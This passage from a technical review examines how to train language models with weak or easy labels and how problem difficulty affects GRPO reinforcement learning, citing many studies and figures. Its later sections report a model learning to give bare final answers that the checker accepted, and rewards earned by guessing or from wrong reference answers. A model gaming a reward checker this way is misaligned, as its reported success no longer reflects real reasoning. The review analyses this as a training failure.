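- In the mixed regime, from about $256 to just under $1,024, there is money for enough weak labels to level off but too few correct ones. A combination does best.
- In the quality-dominant regime, at the largest budgets, correct labels alone are enough and weak ones add nothing.

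Their results for three data sets show the shift. The last two columns are calculated from the price and the best share of weak labels.

| Budget | Student's accuracy | Best share of weak labels | Weak labels bought | Correct labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 | 0 |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 1,220 | about 135 |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 420 | about 980 |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0 | 4,097 |

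Take the $257 budget. If N labels are 90% weak, they cost 0.9N × $0.10 + 0.1N × $1 = $0.19N, so the money buys about 1,350 labels. Roughly $122 goes on weak labels and $135 on correct ones. Spending everything on one kind would have bought 2,570 weak labels or 257 correct ones, and either gave a less accurate student on average. (The shares are rounded, so the counts are rough.)

The weak labels teach the student what the task is, and the correct labels then improve its judgement. At a cost of $257, choosing the examples the student was least certain about to receive correct labels raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error. Putting two worked examples in the prompt helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at a cost of $65. The confidence loss did not help.

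The budget leaves out the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train their weak annotator. At $1 each, these labels would cost more than the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the weak model stands in for a person who already has some skill, but not if someone plans to train a cheap annotator from scratch.

Larger student models need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct examples drew out most of what Llama-3-70B knew but did not reliably do so for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples. When a strong model already understands the task, a few labels from a real expert are therefore probably a better use of money than many from weaker annotators. The experiment did not include competition mathematics, where a strong model may lack the ability to solve the problems as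 well as the instructions, and where correct labels may be unavailable at any price.

### Whether weak models fail in the way people do

The main objection to all these experiments, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that small models may make different mistakes from people. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, mistakes included, so it may imitate human errors much more easily than those of a small model. For example, stopping at 155 on the AIME problem about m⁴ + 1 is a natural human slip, and a model trained on thousands of student solutions probably had similar slips in its training data. In Li and Cai's theory, the student inherits exactly those errors that it can express. If these include human misconceptions, results with model annotators overestimate how much a student can improve on a human annotator.

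Their second worry is that the student may already have read correct answers to similar problems, whereas no such answers exist for a problem that nobody has solved.

Burns and colleagues partly answer this objection with experiments on artificial mistakes. Errors that were easy to imitate made the student worse, but the confidence loss could still recover some of the lost performance. Larger students also copied fewer of the annotator's errors, though this trend comes from the kind of errors that are unrepresentative according to the objection.

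Evidence from human mistakes is less reassuring. In Zhu and Kang's experiment with database queries, real annotators' errors lowered the scores of even the largest models. That experiment used reinforcement learning and did not measure whether the models outperformed the annotators, so it shows that strong models learn human errors but not that they learn all of them. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which third graders, aged about eight or nine, would supply the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say they have not yet tested their filter on noisy human labels.

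## Transfer between easy and hard training problems

When annotators make too many mistakes on hard problems, one option is to have them label only easier ones, where their labels are reliable. This works if easy-to-hard generalisation is strong, meaning that training on the easier problems also improves the model on the hard ones. Studies of supervised fine-tuning disagree about how strong it is, partly because they define "hard" differently.

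### Ways to measure difficulty

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses seven measures of difficulty. Six describe the question from a person's point of view: its school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it requires (from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument), its length, the length of its answer and the number of reasoning steps. By the seventh measure, a question is harder when a group of smaller models gives the right answer a lower probability. The measures correlate only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one measure can be easy by another.

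Designers of school tests often use item response theory, which works out difficulty from who answers what correctly. The one-parameter version gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

A test taker whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one point higher and falls to 12% if it is two points lower. About 12% of contestants solved question 13 of the 2010 AIME, so if they all had an ability of 0, its difficulty would be about 2.

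A program takes a table of right and wrong answers and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. This helps when contestants attempt different questions, because a question that only strong contestants try would otherwise look too easy. If everyone attempts every question, the one-parameter model ranks the questions in the same order as a count of failures.

The test takers can also be language models, in which case a hard question is one that many models get wrong. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used both kinds of test taker. For multiple-choice questions they added a guessing probability c:

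$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

With four options and c = 0.25, a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty is right 62.5% of the time.

### Easy labels that did almost as well as hard ones

Hase and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B, a base model from Meta, either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. They measured

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}},$$

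where the three terms are accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after no examples and after hard examples. Suppose the untrained model scores 50%, hard examples raise this to 60% and easy ones to 58%. The share recovered is 8/10 = 80%. (In weak-to-strong experiments, the gap starts from the annotator's score instead.)

The simplest training method put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. The table gives the results, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

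| Questions | Easy | Hard | Share of gap recovered | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gap. Only the ARC results support this firmly, since on StrategyQA the true share could be anywhere from −21% to 165%. Even on ARC, the model had little room to improve. Across all ARC questions, it scored 86% with no examples and 92% with ten.

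Fine-tuning the model on 160 examples gave similar results on most of the data sets. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on easy problems transferred less well to hard ones. The share recovered on MMLU stayed near 100% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a few examples draw out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the examples. On GSM8K, for example, the untrained model solved 4.8% of the problems, and 56.2% when given eight worked examples. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how to lay out an answer. To test the effect of format, the researchers wrote trivially simple examples in the right format for MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy still depended on the difficulty of the examples, so format alone does not explain the transfer.

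### Cheaper and cleaner labels

Easy labels can be the better purchase if they are nearly as useful as hard ones, because they cost less. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 40 easy labels cost the same as 20 hard ones. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and at equal cost the easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions.

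They also assumed that annotators make twice as many mistakes on hard questions as on easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy labels gave better results than training on hard labels once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These error rates are plausible, since experts score about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on difficult GPQA questions.

The arguments about label price and noise are stronger for short answers than for worked solutions, since He and colleagues found that training on mostly wrong solutions to hard problems helped more than training on nearly error-free solutions to subtasks.

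Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. Hase and colleagues gave the model school science questions, then tested it on college science and mathematics. Grade 8 examples recovered 74% of the gap, and grade 3 examples recovered 57%.

### Ten levels of difficulty

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) divided difficulty more finely and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers estimated how hard each question is by applying the one-parameter model to existing results for thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They then sorted each data set into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest).

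| Data set | Content | Models | Questions | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 5,611 | 1,170 | 117 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 4,354 | 5,250 | 525 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 5,870 | 1,319 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 4,359 | 12,032 | about 1,203 |
| MATH, level 5 only | Competition mathematics | 4,437 | 1,324 | about 132 |
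| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 4,433 | 756 | about 76 |

The difficulty ranking hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues repeated the estimate with a random quarter of the models (the rank correlation was at least 0.998). Two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the estimates also scored lower on the harder bins.

They then took seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each data set, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each bin for five passes, tested it on the other nine bins, and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

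Gains were largest in neighbouring difficulty bins and shrank with distance. For example, Qwen2.5-14B trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions improved on other easy ones, but its gains quickly faded from bin 5 upwards. On several data sets, training on a distant bin, whether easier or harder, left the model worse than before. On BBH, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones.

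The results differed a great deal between data sets. Training on ARC changed almost nothing, whichever difficulty bin Kordi and colleagues used. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between difficulty levels, but the Llama models did not.

Some of these patterns may have other causes. The MuSR results are noisy because each bin has only 76 test questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of almost 6 points. Kordi and colleagues also list only one random seed. The MMLU-Pro results are much more reliable, with over 1,200 questions per bin. Bins in a mixed collection such as BBH probably also contain different kinds of task, so neighbouring bins may share skills as well as difficulty.

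The style of the solutions also complicates the MATH results. Fine-tuning on the data set's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by Qwen or Llama models, but only for problems those models could solve. The hardest bins therefore presumably kept more of the original solutions, which could make hard problems look like worse training material than they are. The evaluation also stopped each answer at 256 tokens, which is short for a competition problem.

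### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Kordi and colleagues found little connection between difficulty for models and the usual human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for number of steps on GSM8K. The correlation for number of steps on MATH was −0.08, and on MMLU-Pro longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). According to the caption for the paper's full set of correlations, answer length is always negatively related to difficulty, which contradicts the positive correlation on MATH.

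One grade 3 question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was so difficult for models that it fell in bin 9, and both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B got it wrong. A grade 8 question about the harm a dam does to a river fell in bin 0.

A question also looks hard if its stored answer is wrong, because the program marks right answers as wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins and found no widespread mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five mislabelled questions, under 4% of the bin.

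Ding and colleagues found much closer agreement between people and models. For about 100 pairs of questions per data set, they asked people which question was harder. The majority agreed with the model-based ranking on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of pairs from Winogrande, a test of common sense. Guessing would give 50%. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues chose the subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgements, which would raise the agreement.

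The two groups also measured difficulty for people differently. Ding and colleagues asked people directly, whereas most of Kordi and colleagues' human measures are stand-ins such as question length or school grade. A low correlation with question length does not mean that models and people disagree about difficulty.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, make a case for human measures of difficulty. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activations. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty on competition mathematics, but only 0.58 with model-based difficulty on GSM8K. As Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved during reinforcement learning, the human-difficulty probe got better and the model-difficulty probe got worse. But the two probes used different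 data sets, and because the competition problems come from contests of very different levels, the human-difficulty probe might partly recognise the style of contest.

### Competitions, chess and paired questions

To test transfer, Ding and colleagues also divided the training problems into seven bins by difficulty and fine-tuned one model on each. They compared these models with one trained on the same number of problems of mixed difficulty. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for competition mathematics and GSM8K. For chess puzzles, they used a version of GPT-2 already trained on chess games.

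Training helped most when the test problems were about as hard as the training problems. On competition mathematics and GSM8K, models trained on the harder bins did much worse than the model trained on a mixture. In chess, training helped across a wider range of difficulties. These results are only indirect evidence about models that reason at length, because the solutions to the competition problems averaged 31 tokens, so the model saw very little reasoning during training.

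In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied transfer from hard problems to easy ones. They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied noisy reference answers. They wrote pairs of questions in which the hard one contains the easy one. For example, the easy question might ask how many bedrooms two houses have if each has three. The hard one would then add that each bedroom has two windows and ask for the number of windows.

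Their consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i P(\text{easy}_i)\,P(\text{hard}_i)}{\sum_i P(\text{hard}_i)}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on two pairs of questions. In the first pair, it solves the easy question 90% of the time and the hard one 80% of the time. In the second, it solves them 50% and 20% of the time. Its score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 82%, although its average on the easy questions is 70%. On programming tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1%, so when it solved the harder version of a task, it failed the easy one about one time in eight.

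The 2024 team then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the mix of easy and hard ones and training three times on each mixture. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, though 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone. This is weak evidence about accuracy on hard problems. Consistency tends to rise with overall ability, so the hard problems may simply have made the model better at arithmetic.

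### Why the findings conflict

| | Source of difficulty | Model before training | Training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mainly people | Base model, 70 billion parameters | 8 to 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning | Untrained model and training on hard questions |
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Number of steps | Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning on 2,500 problems | Other mixtures |
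| Ding and colleagues | People or models, depending on the data set | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-2 | Fine-tuning on one of seven bins | Training on mixed difficulty |
| Kordi and colleagues | Models | Instruction-trained, 1 to 14 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on one of ten bins | Untrained model |

Kordi and colleagues argue that measuring difficulty by grade level makes transfer from grade 3 to grade 8 questions look better than it would between bins that differ in difficulty for a model. If grade 3 questions are spread across all ten bins of model difficulty, a training set of "easy" questions already contains many that are hard for models.

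This probably explains part of the conflict, but two results don't fit that explanation. Hase and colleagues also found good transfer with their model-based measure. Ding and colleagues found the best transfer between similar difficulties on competition mathematics and chess, where difficulty was based on human performance.

The starting model may matter more. In the earlier example, easy training gives 58% and hard training 60%. If the base model starts at 50%, easy training recovers 80% of the gain from hard training. If instruction training has already raised the model to 58% and the final scores stay the same, easy training recovers none of it. Kordi and colleagues' models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had fewer of these gains left to make. They also went through five passes of fine-tuning, which can damage a model in ways that ten examples in a prompt cannot.

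There is less disagreement about the effect of the gap's size. Hase and colleagues also saw transfer weaken as they moved from grade 8 examples to grade 3. Dividing problems into ten difficulty bins allows larger and more precise gaps than dividing them into easy and hard. No study has varied the difficulty measure, the training method and the gap one at a time, so nobody can yet say exactly how much each contributes.

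### Long solutions against hard problems

Hard problems usually have long solutions, so their value might come from the length. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, tried to separate the effects of length and difficulty by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on sets of equal size and similar solution length. In one comparison, each example in the long set joined two unrelated easy problems, such as how quickly 48 blacksmiths can shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs are left over after packing 25,197,624 of them in fours. Each example in the hard set was one difficult problem, such as a physics question about a sliding ladder.

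Training on the long set and training on the hard set gave nearly the same results. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% after either one. In a second comparison, which used problems generated from lists of mathematical topics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after the long set and 10% after the hard one, a difference of one question in 30.

Equal scores support the claim only if the hard problems were really harder. One of the generated "difficult" problems refers to a quadratic equation without giving it. It also includes the dimensions of a box, which have no clear connection to the question. A model may learn little from such a problem, whatever its difficulty.

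Shen and colleagues then kept difficulty constant and varied the length of the solutions, with 300 examples at each length. Raising the length from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens increased accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.6% to almost 93%, and on GPQA-Diamond from 56.9% to over 63%. Each doubling added roughly two points. But the longest set also contained eight times as much text as the shortest, about 3.6 million tokens compared with 450,000. A fairer test would compare 300 solutions of 12,000 tokens with 2,400 solutions of 1,500 tokens.

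In wrong answers, the words "but" and "wait" also made up almost 9% of the text after training on the shortest solutions, compared with about 2% after training on the longest. The model trained on the longest solutions changed direction less often in its failed attempts, which is consistent with the earlier finding that models learn the structure of long reasoning traces.

Finally, they built a set of 1,000 examples, of which 800 joined two mathematics problems and 200 were single problems. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 95.6% on MATH-500 and 71.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

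The length of the solutions may also account for part of the gain that Guha and colleagues got from questions that drew long responses.

### What an annotator can do with the easier part

How hard a problem is for people determines whether an annotator can label it, but how hard it is for the model seems to have more influence on what the model learns from it. Some problems that people solve easily are hard for the model, and labels on these are probably more useful than labels on problems the model already solves. To find them, the annotator can sample several of the model's attempts at each labelled problem and look for low solve rates.

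Because transfer fades with distance, the annotator should also label problems as close as possible to the limit of reliable work. Going past it is worthwhile only if the errors stay moderate, and for short answers the thresholds in Hase and colleagues' experiment give a rough guide. The set should still include easier problems, since a mixture did better than the hardest problems alone in two of the fine-tuning studies. (In reinforcement learning the choice is different, because a problem the model never solves gives no reward.)

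Long solutions can also make easy problems more useful for training. A strong model can write long reasoning traces for them, and the annotator only has to check the final answers. Joining two problems in one example also lengthens the training text without new labels. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this could replace some hard problems, though their traces came from strong reasoning models and they tested only Qwen models.

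Training on a narrow range of easy problems can also make a model worse, as the drops below the untrained model show. An annotator who can get a few trusted answers to hard problems should keep them for testing. With 100 such problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the test would reveal a large drop but not a small one.

Labels on easy problems are least certain to help on problems no one can solve. Hase and colleagues think their examples drew out knowledge the models already had, and do not claim the examples taught new skills. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the hard test questions, with answers, during pretraining. They recommend testing on private questions, or on questions collected after the model's training data.

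## Training problems the model almost never solves

A correct answer to a hard problem is of little use in reinforcement learning if the model never reaches it, because there is no success to reinforce.

### Groups without a signal

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so every advantage is 0 when all attempts fail or all succeed, and the model learns only from mixed groups. With 16 attempts and a solve rate of p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶, and the variance of the reward is p(1 − p).

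| Solve rate | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Chance of a mixed group | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 15% | 15% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 81% | 81% | 0.09 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.25 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 81% | 0.09 |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 15% | 0.01 |

The variance of a pass/fail reward is greatest at a solve rate of 50%. GRPO partly offsets low variance by dividing by the standard deviation. With one success in 16 attempts, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 7.7, compared with 16 when half the attempts succeed. So a very hard problem has little influence on training mainly because most of its groups contain no success.

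*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished during training, leaving mostly the drift penalty.

### Filtering by solve rate

Researchers usually sample the model before training and drop the easiest and hardest problems to avoid wasting attempts. Rahman and colleagues kept problems that the model solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) drops problems solved 0 or 12 times in 12, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) drops those with a solve rate of 0 or above 0.9. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps only problems with a solve rate from 30% to 50%.

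Filtering out problems that a model fails in all 16 attempts discards 85% of the problems with a true solve rate of 1%, 44% of those at 5% and 19% of those at 10%. Some of the discarded problems would have produced groups with both correct and incorrect attempts quite often. Sometimes the filter removes every problem. Rahman and colleagues could not use their smaller models on graph puzzles because those models solved none in 16 attempts.

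The filter also goes out of date as the model learns. *sGPO* (2026) measured solve rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after one pass over the training data. The share of problems it never solved fell from 37.6% to 29.6%, and the share it solved at least three quarters of the time rose from 9.1% to 34.4%. A filter applied only before training would have removed problems the model could soon have learned from and kept many it had already mastered. Filters based on human ratings, such as Lugoloobi and Russell's restriction to MATH problems of level 3 and above, avoid this problem but don't guarantee mixed groups.

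Some of the problems a model never solves should be discarded. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, collected 8,922 problems that Qwen3-4B failed in all 64 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged 5,922 of them complete and answerable, so about a third were apparently broken. Some referred to a missing figure. GPT-5.4's majority answer over three attempts matched the stored answer for only 958 problems. The others may have wrong stored answers, or GPT-5.4 may have failed them, and an annotator who cannot solve them cannot tell which.

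### Whether the hardest problems teach the most

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached a conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* that seems to contradict filtering. They trained models with GRPO on a tenth of the available problems and compared ways to choose that tenth. The "hardest" problems were those with the lowest solve rates before training, measured over 5 attempts on GSM8K and 10 on a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them. Each run had 1,000 updates with groups of eight attempts. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points.

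| Test and model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Object tracking, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Object tracking, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Object tracking, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

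The hardest tenth gave the best result in every row. On GSM8K, it beat the easiest tenth by 22 to 31 points but a random tenth by only 1 to 5. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against training on easy problems than for choosing the hardest ones. Each object-tracking run used only about 12 training problems, because the whole training set had 125.

A gain of 39.4 points also means Qwen3-14B started below 61% on grade-school word problems, which is low for a model of its size and date. Some of its answers may have been marked wrong because they were in the wrong format or were cut off at the length limit, and fixing that may account for some of the gain.

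Pikus and colleagues explain their result by the share of groups that were mixed. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of groups were mixed when it trained on the hardest tenth of problems, and 4% when it trained on the easiest. Across models and selection rules, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.66). Llama-3.1-8B was much worse at GSM8K before training, so even its easiest problems produced mixed groups 21% of the time, and the advantage of the hardest tenth over the easiest shrank to 4 points.

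The same reasoning justifies the filter, so the two approaches rely on the same mechanism, but they treat problems with no observed success differently. Pikus and colleagues kept these problems, and there were probably a lot of them, because Qwen3-4B had a solve rate below 25% on 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems. They didn't test whether dropping them would have helped further. Five failures in five attempts are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, since a model with a 20% solve rate on a problem would fail all five about a third of the time.

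The paper presents the method as a way to use a limited annotation budget, but measuring solve rates requires a reference answer for every problem in the pool, so the selection saves training time but not labels. The paper also reports that only the hardest tenth improved results on AIME 2025, but pass@8 rose from 33.3% to 40.0% on 15 questions, which is one more question solved.

### Changing the mix of difficulty

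*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* has the most informative recent test of harder training problems. It grouped the problems in the MATH training set by how often each model solved them in eight attempts, trained the model with GRPO on each group separately, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, whose problems are harder than most of the training set.

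| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.7% | 30.1% | 15.0% |
| All of them | 33.5% | 39.4% | 17.0% |
| Solved 8 times in 8 | 33.0% | 38.1% | 15.5% |
| Solved at least once | 34.1% | 41.7% | 15.8% |
| Never solved | 32.1% | 27.7% | 15.6% |

(The paper defines the group "solved at least once" in two ways, with and without the problems solved every time.)

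The clearest result is for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, it scored 14 points lower than after training on problems it could sometimes solve, and slightly lower than before training. Its averages over all five tests were 35.5% and 47.6% for the two training sets. The gain from removing the unsolved problems is much less certain. For the 7-billion-parameter model it is 2.2 points on OlympiadBench, where each score has a standard error of almost 2. The paper also reports two sets of scores for the smallest model trained on the full set, averaging 37.6% and 36.7%, so differences of a point mean little. DeepSeek-Math's scores hardly changed, whichever problems it trained on.

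The larger Qwen model got worse when trained on problems it never solved at the start, although such problems should only waste time. To see why, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. The model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 before training.

| Training problem | Average MATH-500 score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 8 times in 8 | 66.3% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
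| Solved sometimes | 67.3% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| Never solved | 63.5% | 48.0% | 71.4% |

For three of the ten unsolved problems, the model never earned a reward, and its score stayed within about a point of where it started. For the other seven, it eventually learned to get the reward almost every time, and the change in its score ranged from a gain of 7.4 points to a loss of 16.

The worst drops in accuracy came from lucky answers. In one geometry problem the model wrote only the final answer, 40, and the checker accepted it. GRPO reinforces a correct response most strongly when it is the only one in its group of eight, so training made the model more likely to skip the reasoning. Over 58 steps the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The responses shortened before the scores dropped, so response length could serve as an early warning.

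Another danger is that a problem may look hard only because its reference answer is wrong. One such problem asks for the total cost of a man's pills over 14 days. The reference answer is $41, the cost for a single day, while the model correctly answers $574.

In programming, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems, with three runs of each. The models trained only on hard problems did worse on a coding test but remained competitive on mathematics. In *Chart-RL* (2026), by contrast, training on hard chart-reading tasks raised accuracy from about 35% to 41.1% on one held-out test and from about 36% to 40.6% on another, while training on easy tasks lowered both slightly. But the model already solved about 20% of those hard tasks when training began. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains both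 successes and failures 83% of the time, so these tasks would have counted as medium in the MATH experiment.

Training for a long time on hard problems can also make a model forget how to solve easy ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, demonstrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained it on a set in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then applied GRPO. When GRPO concentrated on rare digits, pass@k rose at first but later fell because the network got worse at the common ones. Concentrating on common digits lowered pass@k. They report a similar trade-off in language models, where hard problems add little to the average reward but do most to extend the range of problems the model can solve. The digit experiment let the researchers control everything the network had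 seen, but a digit classifier has no reasoning steps, so it can't show how strong the effect is in mathematics.

### Rewriting a problem so that guesses can succeed

Chen and colleagues tried to produce successes on problems that the model never solves by rewriting the questions. They started with the 958 problems that survived their check with GPT-5.4 and had a language model rewrite each one in three ways. For the AIME problem about m⁴ + 1, the versions would look like this:

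- With four choices, the question comes with options such as 110, 127, 134 and 155. The model can test each option for divisibility by 289 and take the smallest that passes, which is much easier than finding 110 unaided.
- With ten choices, the model has more options to test and a smaller chance of guessing right.
- With a partly hidden answer, the question adds that the answer looks like "1 _ _".

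In every version, the model must write out the answer, not just its letter. On the four-choice versions, it was right 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the model knew the answer to some questions and guessed the rest, about two thirds of its right answers would have been guesses. Training on those guesses rewards reasoning that did not lead to the answer.

Chen and colleagues first tested the rewritten problems with supervised fine-tuning. They collected the model's successful attempts at one version, fine-tuned the model on them and gave it the original questions without options or hints. Accuracy on those questions rose from zero to 11.1% after training on four-choice versions, 15.5% after ten-choice versions and 18.9% after versions with partly hidden answers. Training transferred better from versions whose answers were harder to guess.

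These percentages probably overstate what the model learned, because it was tested on the same questions and answers it had trained on. On 192 separate problems that Qwen had also failed in all 64 attempts, Qwen3-4B scored only 4.3% and Llama-3.2-3B 2.5% after fine-tuning with partly hidden answers. Much of the 18.9% may therefore come from memorised answers.

The full method uses reinforcement learning and moves each problem through the versions from easiest to hardest. A problem starts with four choices. Each time the model gets at least half of its attempts right, the problem moves up a level, first to ten choices, then to the partly hidden answer and finally to the original question. The table compares this method with GRPO on the original problems and with two kinds of hint that the model writes itself. All test questions are in their original form.

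| Test | Model | Untrained | GRPO on original problems | General hints | Partial solutions | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 held-out problems, failed 64 times in 64 | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 452 olympiad problems | Qwen3-4B | 15.7% | 16.4% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 5.1% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
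| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 31.9% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 51.7% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Training on the rewritten versions led to about 19 correct answers on the held-out hard problems for Qwen and 17 for Llama, averaged over three runs. The gain for Llama is more convincing because plain GRPO didn't improve its results on these problems, as expected when the training problems provide no signal. Qwen improved even with plain GRPO, perhaps because Qwen models can improve under uninformative rewards. But plain GRPO also lowered Qwen's AIME 2024 score by 15 points, consistent with the harm from unsolved problems in the MATH experiment.

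Gains on other hard tests were smaller. Qwen improved by 2.9 points on the olympiad problems, or about 13 problems, and its AIME 2025 score fell slightly after training, from 41.7% to 40.3%. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose much more, from 23.6% to 36.0%, but plain GRPO also raised that score to 31.8%.

This method needs only the correct answer to each problem, not a worked solution, but rewriting a problem as multiple choice makes a wrong answer more harmful. A wrong stored answer of 611 is harmless in the ordinary question because the model almost never gives it. In the four-choice version, 611 would appear as an option, and the model would earn a reward about a quarter of the time by choosing it. Llama's results are consistent with this. Its MATH-500 score was 24.2% after training on all 8,922 problems, 28.0% after Chen and colleagues removed the questions that looked unanswerable, and 32.2%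 with only the 958 checked problems. Qwen's score hardly changed.

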